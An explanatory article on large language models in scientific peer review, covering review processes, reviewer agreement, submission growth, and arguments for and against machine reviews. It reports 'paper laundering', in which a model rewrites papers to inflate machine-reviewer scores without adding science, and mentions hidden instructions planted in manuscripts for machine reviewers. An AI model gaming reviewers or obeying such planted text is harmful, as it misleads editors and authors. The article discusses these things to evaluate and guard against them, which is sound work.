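# Large language models in scientific peer review and the integrity of the review record

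## How peer review works and where language models enter it

In peer review, researchers judge their colleagues' work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. These reviewers, also called referees, are mostly unpaid. Each writes a report on whether the work is sound, new and worthwhile, and an editor, a senior researcher or a panel then uses the reports to make a decision.

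Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some peer reviewers have used large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. Some reviewers use them to polish their English, while others have them write the report, sometimes against the rules. Scientists disagree about whether such use can be made reliable or inherently damages peer review. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who does what in a review and how well reviewers did before they had LLMs.

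### From submission to decision

When a group of biologists sends a paper to a journal in the Nature family, an editor reads it first and may reject it without sending it for review, which researchers call a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor invites a few specialists, commonly two or three, to review the manuscript in confidence. The reviewers usually know who wrote it but stay anonymous to the authors. Each reviewer writes a report for the authors and can add private remarks for the editor. The editor weighs the reports rather than counting votes, and sometimes sides with one reviewer against two. The editor then writes to the authors to reject the paper, accept it or, for most papers that aren't rejected, request a revision, which the same reviewers may also see.

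Reviewers' reports vary widely in how many criticisms they contain. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) counted the separate criticisms in the first-round reports on 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers had an average of 2.9 reports each, and the reports had an average of 8.8 criticisms, ranging from 1 to 72. The count was possible only because these journals publish the reports alongside some of their articles, a policy called transparent peer review. Most journals do not publish their reports.

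Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced language models, publish mainly through conferences, which review full papers on a fixed schedule. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) describes the process at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs. Reviewers read and score the papers they receive. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers, recruits reviewers, checks the quality of their reports, runs the discussion and writes a summary with a recommendation. Senior area chairs go over the borderline cases, and the program chairs make the final decisions. Some reviewers are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other papers as a condition of submitting their own.

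*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), program chairs of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), describes the conference's 2021 review process. Authors submitted papers by 28 May, saw their first reviews on 3 August, had a week to respond and received decisions on 28 September. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The organizers published the reviews of accepted papers and kept the rest private unless the authors chose otherwise. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts reviews and scores publicly while discussion is still under way, which is why so much research on machine use in reviewing relies on ICLR data.

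Panels of reviewers assess grant proposals. At the US National Institutes of Health, a large funder, typically three panel members read a proposal closely, write critiques and score it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then meets and usually discusses only the better-scoring proposals, and every member without a conflict of interest scores them. The applicant receives the critiques and, if the panel discussed the proposal, a summary of the discussion. An advisory council reviews the results, and the director of the relevant institute decides what to fund. The public can look up funded grants but not the critiques. Confidentiality matters more for grant proposals than for journal submissions because a proposal describes work that the applicant has not yet done and that a rival could do first.

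### The review record

Peer review produces a record of the reports, scores, discussions and decision letters that document how people judged a paper or proposal. Editors, authors and, where the record is public, other scientists rely on it. They can reasonably do so only if three conditions hold. First, each report must be the judgement of an accountable expert who has the relevant knowledge, read the work, formed the opinion and will answer for it. Second, the report's statements must be true, so any flaw the reviewer describes must be in the paper and any earlier work the reviewer cites must exist. Third, the reports must be independent of one another, so that three reviewers provide three separate opinions.

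A review should be accurate, express the reviewer's own judgement and be independent of the other reviews, and each of these conditions can fail separately. A reviewer who submits a flawless report written by a language model has filed true statements that are not their own judgement. Another may judge a paper honestly but ask a model for related work and pass on a reference to a work that does not exist. Three reviewers of the same paper may consult the same model and each agree with every word they sign, while the editor mistakes something closer to one opinion for three. These problems existed before ChatGPT. Senior scientists delegate reports to their students, tired readers misread tables, and reviewers in a small field share the same prejudices.

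### How far human reviewers agree

Any complaint about machine reviews needs a human baseline, and NeurIPS has measured one twice. In 2014, the program chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%), and the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

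The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers and did not tell the committees about it. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and that each rejected, on average, 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. One committee picked 29 papers for special prominence and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Discussion barely changed the agreement between the committees, whose average scores correlated at 0.575 before it and 0.586 after.

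The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. Had they accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. Many of the papers they disagreed on were also borderline cases that the area chairs said could go either way. Counting these as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. Reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones. When Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later, they found that review scores were related to how often other researchers had cited the papers rejected in 2014, but not the accepted ones. This difference is notable even though citations are a poor measure of quality.

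After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence also attributed about half of the variation in scores to opinion peculiar to the individual reviewer. This is why conferences average several reviews, and why it matters that the reviews are independent. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, model each review as the paper's quality, with a variance of 1, plus random noise with a variance of 2.45. "Quality" here means only what all reviewers' judgements have in common. Averaging three independent reviews cuts the noise variance to 2.45/3, or about 0.82, so two such averages should correlate at 1/(1 + 0.82), or 0.55, which matches the correlation between the two committees of 2014. In the same model, the average of three independent reviews correlates with quality at about 0.74. Three copies of one review correlate with quality at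 only 0.54, the same as a single review, although an editor would feel more confident because the reviews agree.

Even when two committees agree, both can be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if they both chose papers by the number of references. Comparing a machine's verdict with a committee's is also of limited use, because in the experiments a second human committee often reached a different verdict.

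Acceptance decisions may have become less consistent since 2021. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a similar model to ICLR's first-round scores. They estimated that fresh reviewers would have accepted 56% of the accepted papers again in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, when chance alone would give 32%. These estimates come from simulations, not a third experiment. Up to 2025, they found, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers stood out, so ordinary disagreement decided more cases. They attribute most of the further decline in 2027 to a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

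### The growing load

When a system has too many papers, each paper can be expected to get fewer reviews. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to figures that Arbuzov and colleagues collected. Journal submissions have also grown, though less sharply. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since late 2022, according to *More Versus Better* (2026), the abstract of a seminar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology by a member of the journal's AI task force.

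ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, according to its official retrospective (ICLR, 2026). The totals reported for 2027 are unofficial. In an October social media post, Hiemstra (2026) gave 60,000, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite a report in *Nature* that the total was expected to pass that number. A lower figure of about 56,000 probably comes from misreading the image in Hiemstra's post. The image shows a table of submissions ending at 55,972 for 2026, under the statement that ICLR 2027 drew more submissions than all previous years combined. Since the official count for 2026 is about a third of 55,972, that figure looks like the running total through 2026, and the 2027 total would then be higher. The firmest number for 2027 comes from Arbuzov and colleagues, who found that 40,458 papers had public ratings by early November 2026, from 125,048 reviews. At an assumed three hours per review,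 that comes to 188 working years, though the same researchers assumed two hours in their NeurIPS calculation.

The number of reviewers has nearly kept pace with submissions, but expertise is scarcer. ICLR listed 8,950 reviewers for 7,262 submissions in 2024, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and 21,674 for 19,525 in 2026, according to the ICLR fact sheet. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer, and ICLR's chairs wrote that much of the recent growth at machine-learning venues comes from papers on which no author is qualified to review. Organizers therefore recruit more widely, and people with less experience face more papers on a short deadline, conditions in which some reviewers turn to chatbots.

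### What a language model does

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Engineers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a huge collection of existing text well, then train it further on examples and ratings of helpful answers. When a reviewer uploads a paper, the paper becomes part of the text the model continues, so the output can be specific to that paper. Two reviewers who upload the same paper to the same model draw on the same probabilities, which raises the worry that their reviews are not independent.

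Nothing in the basic loop checks whether a sentence is true. Training favours probable text, and because true statements are often probable, models get a great deal right. They are less reliable on facts that are both rare and arbitrary, such as which researchers wrote which paper in which year. No general pattern determines these facts, and the training text may mention each one once or never. The training text does contain millions of citations, so a model can reproduce their form (surnames, a year, a sensible title, a journal), fill every slot with something likely, and cite a paper that does not exist. Later training can make this worse if graders give credit for correct answers and none for "I don't know", because this rewards guessing.

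A language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, which misleads editors and authors who take polish as a sign of care. Connecting the model to a literature search helps because its input then includes details of real papers, but the model can still misdescribe them.

### A ladder of uses

Reviewers' use of language models ranges from correcting punctuation to producing a review without opening the paper. These uses can be roughly ordered by how much of the judgement passes from the reviewer to the model. In 2026 ICML ran two policies side by side, one that banned language models altogether and a permissive one that allowed limited help. The permissive policy, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, set its limit partway along this range, allowing the uses that hand over less judgement and prohibiting the rest.

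| Use | What the model supplies | What the reviewer supplies | ICML 2026 permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Wording | Reading, criticisms, verdict | Allowed |
| Understanding the paper | Summaries and explanations | Criticisms, verdict | Allowed |
| Searching literature | Related work | Comparison with the paper, verdict | Allowed as help with understanding related work |
| Suggesting criticisms | Possible strengths, weaknesses and questions | Selection and checking | Banned |
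| Drafting the whole report | Criticisms and text | Editing at most, and a signature | Banned |
| Official machine review | Criticisms and text, under a label | Nothing; the venue commissions it | Outside the policy |

In a polished review, a person wrote the criticisms and a model improved the wording. This is the least contentious use, and it matters most to reviewers who work in a second language. Reviewers also use models to help them understand a paper, but a reviewer who relies on a wrong summary will criticize the paper for things it does not say. This use also means giving a confidential manuscript to a software company, so ICML required tools that do not train on what users upload. Using a model to search the literature risks introducing fabricated references. Even so, ICML reviewers reported these three uses most often.

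The fourth step, asking a model for a paper's weaknesses, is the contested one. A reviewer who does this and keeps the two that hold up has still exercised judgement, but somebody else could have obtained the same list with the same request. ICML banned this step, along with asking for an outline or for questions to put to the authors. Reviewers can easily break the rule by accident, since a model asked for a summary may well include a paragraph on the paper's limitations. At the next step, the model supplies both the criticisms and the text, and a person submits the machine-written review under their own name.

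An official machine review may contain much the same text as one that a reviewer generates and submits as their own, but the journal or conference commissions it and labels it. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence did this in its 2026 round for all 22,977 papers that reached full review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Because the review is not presented as an expert's own judgement, the objection about accountability applies to the organizers rather than the reviewer. The review's statements still have to be true, and the human reports stay independent of it only if reviewers write them before reading it.

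## The case for keeping language models out of reviewing

People who argue for keeping language models out of reviewing mostly object to models judging papers. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) draws on 448 social media posts about the subject and interviews with 14 area chairs and program chairs from leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. In both the posts and the interviews, people broadly agreed that a model may help with clarity and structure, but that humans should decide whether a paper is new, contributes anything and should be accepted. The posts came from keyword searches, so they show which arguments circulate but don't measure how many scientists hold them.

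People who argue for keeping language models out of peer review often conflate two claims. One is that machine judgement inherently damages peer review, however good the model. The other is that nobody has yet shown it to be safe. Better models and careful trials could settle whether it is safe, but not whether it belongs in peer review at all.

### Nobody stands behind the judgement

Bhardwaj's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* (2026) makes the broadest version of the accountability argument. Bhardwaj argues that a peer finds errors but also takes part in the same disputes as the author, cares how they come out and can be embarrassed, and that a language model has no such stake. Authors can also question human reviewers and change their minds. Bhardwaj doubts that authors would work as hard to persuade software, so peer review might improve papers less. And when a machine's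 verdict decides whether a paper is published, it is unclear whether the editor, the publisher or the vendor should answer for it.

One reply is that the reviewer who signs the report is responsible for it, whatever tools they used. Bhardwaj partly agrees but thinks the boundary between assistance and authorship is thin. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) offers a more usable test, under which accountability fails when a reviewer submits an objection, novelty claim or score that they cannot evaluate or explain. A reviewer who gets a possible flaw from a model, checks it against the paper and can defend it to the authors passes this test. So the argument counts against submitting unexamined model output, but not against every use of a model.

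An editor cannot apply the test by reading the report. The blog post *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026) favours supervised pilots, but warns that a supervision requirement takes much more effort to enforce than to write. Its author expects the typical failure to be an overloaded reviewer who lets the model draft everything and skims the result, which looks like careful work from the outside.

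Human reviewers aren't very accountable either. Most are anonymous to the authors, and some hand the work to their students. *The Ethos of the PEERfect REVIEWer* (2026), a guide to reviewers' ethics, accepts a student's help if the reviewer tells the chairs and remains fully answerable, but it rejects delegation to a model because anyone who accepts a review has agreed to read and assess the work personally. The same reason would rule out leaving the whole report to a student, which the guide also rejects. It is a weaker objection to a reviewer who reads the paper and then asks a model what they missed.

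### The manuscript goes to an outside company

A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a commercial chatbot gives unpublished work to a company that the authors never chose. Babker (2026), in *AI-assisted peer review*, reports that the US National Institutes of Health prohibited this for grant proposals because nobody can guarantee where the data goes or who later uses it once a proposal is uploaded. Authors submit their work on the understanding that only the editor and the reviewers will see it, and the upload breaks that understanding even if nothing leaks and the company deletes the file within an hour.

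A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer almost completely answers the privacy objection. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) recommends local assistants for tedious jobs such as checking references, while leaving judgement to people. *Position* (2025), which argues for AI-assisted reviewing, instead proposes that conferences provide privacy-preserving tools whose use others can audit. Neither arrangement makes reviewers more accountable, since a reviewer can sign a local model's report without reading it as easily as a commercial model's. Protecting privacy also does not secure authors' consent. A researcher who received a machine-written review argues in ThePrint that authors have a right to know about such use and to opt out of it.

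### Three reviewers, one model

Independent reviews are valuable because their errors partly cancel out. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, describes a model in which AI saves reviewers time but makes their judgements more alike if they all rely too heavily on the same machine assessment. Under the noise figures that Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei use, the correlation between three reviewers' average score and the paper's quality would fall from 0.74 to about 0.62 if consulting the same chatbot made them share half of their noise variance. A single review reaches 0.54, so roughly three-fifths of the benefit of having three reviewers would be lost.

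The reply is that reviewers can file their own reports before they see the AI's, so that it cannot influence what they write. The UC Davis researchers therefore conclude that the value of AI depends on how a journal designs its workflow. But a journal can set this order only for the assessments it supplies, not when three reviewers privately consult the same chatbot.

Another concern is whose preferences the reviews would reflect. The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be with Science* (2025) warns that a handful of models, each with its own biases, could shape which research gets published and so which directions science takes. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) traces those preferences to training, when people hired to compare a model's answers choose the ones they prefer. The model takes on their preferences, and those of the company that develops the model,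 before any scientist uses it. The OpenAI models that Verma examined favoured benevolence, tolerance of other views and self-directed thinking, which suit an assistant better than a referee who must reject most papers.

Verma's evidence of leniency is weaker than it first looks. In *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026), six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following the conference's own guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly everything, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Verma contrasts this with the conference's acceptance rate of under 25%, but the study's abstract gives a human benchmark of about 67%, which o3 and GPT-5 nearly matched. Leniency therefore looks like a defect of particular models, most of them now old. The point about values doesn't depend on leniency, because a company that trained a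 stricter model would still be choosing how strict a referee should be. A conference could take back some of that choice by writing and publishing its own instructions to the model.

### Reviewers who never learn to review

Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. Reviewing also gives them practice in finding the weak step in someone else's argument, a skill they need for their own research. The Scholarly Kitchen calls peer review an exercise in critical introspection and raises the concern that heavy reliance on AI will weaken the capacity for it.

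The evidence that reviewers lose skill by relying on models is indirect. Babker cites a study of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, apparently because they handed more of their thinking to the tools. The study did not examine peer review, and the association cannot show whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first, so Babker treats the loss of skill as plausible but unproven. A model could also help students learn to review by commenting on their finished drafts. The students would still do the reading and criticism first, and would then get feedback that few receive from a busy supervisor. The training argument is therefore much stronger against models that supply the first list of criticisms than against models that respond to a list the student has written.

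### Authors must answer every point

The bioinformatician Heng Li raised a more practical objection in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), posted on 27 October, and answered his critics four days later. Li points out that authors revising a paper for a journal must respond to every comment, whether a person or a machine wrote it. He has seen a model generate more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and he imagines the despair of authors who have to rebut them one by one. He is much less concerned about machine reviews that authors are free to ignore.

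Thirty points is far more than usual, but one of the human reports that Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted had 72. A human reviewer who lists 30 problems has usually spent hours on the paper, which limits how many such lists authors receive. A reviewer with a chatbot can now produce one in a minute, while the authors may need weeks to run the extra analyses. Babker adds that some of these requests rest on false alarms and that the burden is heaviest for authors without statisticians or other support, but argues this rather than measuring it. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) also argues that authors should not spend half a year waiting for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds.

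Li's critics replied that machine reviews are better than the average human one. He found that many of the studies used AI as the judge and that none had tested machine reviews in a realistic revision cycle, where authors have to answer them. He concedes that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work. An editor could also remove most of the burden by marking which points need a reply, which would take editorial time but wouldn't require a ban. Li's remedies are milder than his conclusion that expert review "without the influence of AI" is essential. He wants editors to have the power to discard reviews that they strongly suspect a model wrote, and he suggests that journals consider giving reviewers automatic AI feedback on their reports. A reviewer who revises a report using that feedback has been influenced by AI, so Li's objection is really to machine-written criticism that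 authors have to answer.

### Not yet shown safe

The case that conferences are moving too fast does not depend on the earlier arguments about peers and stakes. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper at ICML, argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They set two necessary conditions for automation. The system must preserve the diversity of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science. The paper presents measurements to show that current systems fail both.

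To measure diversity, the researchers used software that turns each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then calculated how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning that two lists point in exactly the same direction. They began with all 75,800 reviews of papers at ICLR 2026, of which a detector had labelled 21% as fully machine-written. Machine-written reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The gap was small, about 0.29 standard deviations, but it appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas and grew to 0.35 when they compared only the passages on weaknesses and questions.

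They then had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers, and the gap widened:

| Similarity of reviews | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |

Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed prompt made the machine reviews more alike. They also acknowledge that their measure captures wording as well as opinion, so two reviews that criticize different things can still score as similar. The small gap among real ICLR reviews is therefore a better guide to current practice than the large gap in the experiment, though it depends on the detector's labels.

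The differences in scores are harder to attribute to style. Machine scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. In the model by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper correlate at 1/(1 + 2.45), or about 0.29. Two human scores therefore agree more closely than a human score and a machine score, but less closely than two machine scores. Average human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than average machine scores did. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher machine score 71% of the time. This comparison may favour the humans somewhat, because most of the papers probably had more human reviews than machine-written ones to average.

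For the second condition, the team tested what they call paper laundering. They gave a model a paper's full source text and a machine review, and asked it to rewrite the paper to score higher. The model ran no new experiments, nobody checked its work, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewrites added cautious words such as "may" and confident ones such as "robust", and most of the more substantial changes were interpretations that the results did not support. The rewriting also made the papers more alike. Such a rewrite need not break any conference's rules, unlike hidden instructions to a machine reviewer.

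An increase of 0.45 is modest when ICLR's ratings go up in steps of two, though it could matter for a borderline paper. Only machine reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so the experiment cannot show whether the same polish would also sway human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues respond that tricks that work on one human reviewer don't carry over to the next, while a single rewriting strategy worked on all three reviewing models.

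They give much the same answer to the objection that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. Human reviewers have different backgrounds, so their errors partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors. In response to the claim that laundering improves papers, they say that it changes the text without adding any science. They answer the objection that nobody can enforce a ban by saying that they are not asking for one. They accept AI assistance for reviewers, but want conferences to evaluate a system before it automates any judgement that affects acceptance.

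That evaluation has three requirements. Organizers should attack the system, including with simple rewrites, to test whether it can be manipulated. They should show that it finds errors accurately without too many false alarms, which run as high as 35% in some current tools. And they should publish the prompts, the model versions and how they use the system. Baumann and colleagues also call for surveys of what authors, reviewers and the public want from peer review, studies of whether reviewers catch a model's errors or repeat them, and better rewards for human reviewing. They approve of NeurIPS's 2026 experiment, which randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help or with structured help, and has area chairs judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

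The demand sets no pass mark. Baumann and colleagues do not say how much similarity is too much or what rate of false alarms would be acceptable, so a determined opponent could always ask for another trial. Human reviewing has never had to pass such a test. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) suggests that an automated check acts as a policy once it becomes part of reviewing, so its makers should state what must be true for it to be useful and let the community debate which risks to accept. Academica's *AI-powered reviewing tools like LLMs must first be reviewed themselves* summarizes a similar plea in *Nature* by Giorgio Gilestro, who warns that untested tools could destroy the credibility of reviewing before anyone can build a good system with them.

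The most direct challenge to this case is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), which found that Claude Opus 4.8 made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of well-paid human experts and fabricated no sources. If that result holds up, it answers much of the worry about accuracy. It does not address Baumann and colleagues' two conditions, because King and Worthington did not measure the collective consequences of switching to machine reviews.

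### If the model made no errors

A person can accept that machine reviews are good and still oppose replacing human reviews with them. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, criticizes King and Worthington's methods but believes that language models are excellent reviewers. He has one review his own papers before colleagues see them, yet he sides with those who want peer review to remain human. Imagining a model that never makes a false statement helps show which arguments are compatible with this position.

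Even if a model made no errors, confidentiality would be as serious a problem as before, because the company running the model would still receive the manuscript. Using a local model would still solve this. Authors would no longer have to refute false alarms, but an error-free model could still fail to separate important points from trivial ones, and 30 true but trivial remarks can take weeks to answer.

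Independence among reviewers would matter less for questions of fact. In the same model by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, a single review with a third of the usual noise is as informative as three independent human ones, so three reviewers who copied a sufficiently accurate machine would lose nothing. But the model defines quality as what reviewers' judgements have in common. There is often no agreed answer about whether a question is worth asking or a strange result is worth publishing, and a field that takes all its answers from one source loses the disagreement that might have saved an unpopular idea.

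The need for accountability also depends on the task. Few people would need a named person to vouch for a correct check of the arithmetic. But deciding which work deserves scarce space or money is a use of power. Baumann and colleagues argue that even if a system met both of their conditions, it would still be unclear who is accountable for it and whether the community has agreed to it. This supports keeping people in charge of such decisions, but a model could still check the statistics first.

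The training argument would grow stronger as models improved, because students would have less reason to struggle through a paper alone. Losing the skill they build by doing so would matter because researchers also need it outside reviewing, to decide which published results to build on and to notice when their own experiments have gone wrong.

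## The case for machine help, limited or full

Some scientists want reviewers and journals to use language models openly for particular jobs in peer review, while a person still makes the judgement. Others want models to write the reviews routinely, with human reviewers called in only for the papers that need them. The second view is newer. King and Worthington, who argue for it, found that earlier researchers had at most recommended that AI supplement human reviews.

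### Matching uses to failures

*AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, makes the most detailed case for limited help. For each failure they identify in human review, they examine what a model could do about it, what new risk that would bring and how to contain that risk.

| Failure of human review | Proposed use of models | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
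| Long delays | Find reviewers and draft reports faster | Reviewers lose skills or accept output uncritically | The model assists and a person judges |
| High cost, unevenly shared | Save reviewers' time and widen the pool of reviewers | Manuscripts leak | Models that run locally or don't train on what users upload |
| Uneven quality, low agreement | Examine a paper from several perspectives at once | False statements and learned biases | Search tools and audits for bias |
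| Missed errors | Check mathematics, statistics and citations | Hidden instructions in manuscripts | Defensive training, several models and human oversight |
| Bias | Correct models' biases and help authors who aren't native English speakers | Models undervalue radical ideas and make writing more uniform | Specialized models trained on varied traditions |

They call these pairings hypotheses to test in pilots. They then consider seven objections and find none fatal, though some of their replies are better than others.

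Supporters of machine help argue that many of a model's false statements arise because it has to work without the browser, calculator and library that a human reviewer has. These tools deal with the errors that are easiest to settle, such as a missing reference or a wrong sum, but a model can't use them to look up whether a particular control group was adequate.

Supporters of machine help argue that sharing manuscripts with an AI company adds little new risk to confidentiality if the contract forbids training on the text, because journals already keep manuscripts on commercial cloud servers and editors discuss them over Gmail. Human reviewers have also stolen ideas and held up rivals' papers, which a model has no motive to do. This is a good argument for tools that a journal buys under contract, but it doesn't cover a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a personal chatbot account.

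Porsdam Mann and colleagues take deference more seriously, meaning the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own better judgement. In one study they cite, even highly experienced radiologists changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing an AI's suggestion. Researchers in other fields have tried three remedies: training that stresses personal responsibility, showing how confident the system is, and having it supply information rather than a recommendation. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues also accept reports that a model drafts and a reviewer edits, which they think might take a couple of hours instead of anywhere from a handful to dozens. Giving the reviewer a finished draft is close to the opposite of the third remedy. ICML banned this use even under its permissive policy, so "limited" help can still include extensive use of a model.

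### Bringing hidden use into the open

The publisher Frontiers argues that publishers should govern the use of AI in peer review because many reviewers already use it. About half of the researchers it surveyed said they did. According to Research Information's *Most peer reviewers now use AI*, Frontiers wants mandatory transparency about AI use, training for researchers, stronger oversight, better records of where data comes from, and fair access to trustworthy tools. Frontiers charges authors to publish, so it has a commercial interest in faster reviewing, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives.

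The case for disclosure doesn't depend on models being good reviewers. An editor who knows that a model suggested a criticism can check it with that in mind instead of taking it for an expert's opinion. Researchers at the UC Davis Graduate School of Management call undisclosed use "shadow AI" and note that journals can hardly observe it, let alone measure it.

Disclosure rules have an obvious weakness because they rely on reviewers to disclose their own use of a model. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which only 5% thought it appropriate to base a report on a model's output without disclosing it, while 52% said it was not appropriate under any circumstances. A reviewer who expects that reaction from an editor has good reason not to disclose. A journal can avoid some of this problem by supplying the tool itself, since it can then see the reviewer's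 prompts and the model's answers. Researchers at the UC Davis Graduate School of Management favour this approach. They want "journal-specific" support to cover only tasks that the journal can validate, with a right of reply for authors and pilots that measure, among other things, how novel or risky work fares.

### A filter before the human reviewers

Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, proposes that language models screen papers before human reviewers see them. Software first strips hidden text, metadata, scripts and the authors' names from the manuscript. Three language models running on the journal's own computers then score the paper from 1 to 5 on methods, statistics, clarity and citations. If the average is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2, the paper goes to three human reviewers, who know nothing about the screening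 except that the paper passed. The editor sees the assessments from both the models and the reviewers, and learns who the authors are only after approving the paper. Papers that fail the screening go back to their authors with the models' comments.

Machine help is meant to shorten the queue for peer review. Boos argues that journals lose more time recruiting reviewers than waiting for their reviews. In 2017, editors sent an average of 2.7 invitations for every review they secured, and authors wait about 13 weeks for a first decision. If journals use models to return unready papers within minutes, editors have fewer reviewers to find.

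By default, the models can ask for revisions but can't issue a final rejection. Authors may choose a second mode, in which the models can reject a paper without any person seeing it. Boos suspects that rejection hurts less when nobody witnesses it, but says this needs testing. The rule for these rejections is harsher than it looks, because it applies whenever two of the three models score the paper below 3.5 on the same criterion, whatever the other scores. If the models give whole numbers, a paper with ten fives and two threes for statistics would average 4.67 and still be rejected, even though a three for statistics means "broadly appropriate, minor concerns". Boos describes the thresholds as working values to be adjusted after a pilot.

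Nobody has run that pilot. In the closest precedent Boos cites, Shen and colleagues asked five openly available models to sort 200 transplantation manuscripts into four bands of journal quality. The best set-up was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Boos rightly takes this as a reason to keep human reviewers, but it is also a reason to doubt the filter, because a good paper that the models wrongly send back loses time before any reviewer can notice the mistake. Newer models may well do better, and Boos proposes testing this, first on papers whose fate or flaws are already known and then in a live comparison of machine-only, mixed and human-only reviewing.

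### Machines as the usual reviewers

King and Worthington go further because former journal editors in their experiment usually preferred a model's review to one by a well-paid expert. Their October 2026 paper sets out choices for journals. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, describes one of them, in which review would begin before submission. The journal publishes an official prompt, and authors run it on their own draft, revise and run it again. They submit the paper with the final machine review and a letter explaining where they still disagree with it. The editor reads all this alongside a second machine review, generated from a prompt that the journal keeps private. The editor then makes the decision, calling in human reviewers for hard cases.

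Authors would get criticism in minutes, while they can still act on it. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and has half-seriously proposed a similar scheme, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. The scheme also partly answers Heng Li's complaint about authors having to rebut 30 machine-written points. They would still have to explain why they reject some points, but they could deal with the rest before submitting, without waiting months between rounds.

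With a public prompt, authors can also rerun the official review as often as they like and will learn what gets a favourable review, which is presumably why the journal would keep a second prompt secret. A secret prompt may not be enough, because Baumann and colleagues found that one rewriting strategy raised scores from three different models. Honest authors would adapt too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* argues that when journals reward particular signs of rigour, authors put more effort into those and less into things like better theory and exploratory work. This could happen even if the checks only informed human reviewers, so the argument also applies to Boos's scoring scheme.

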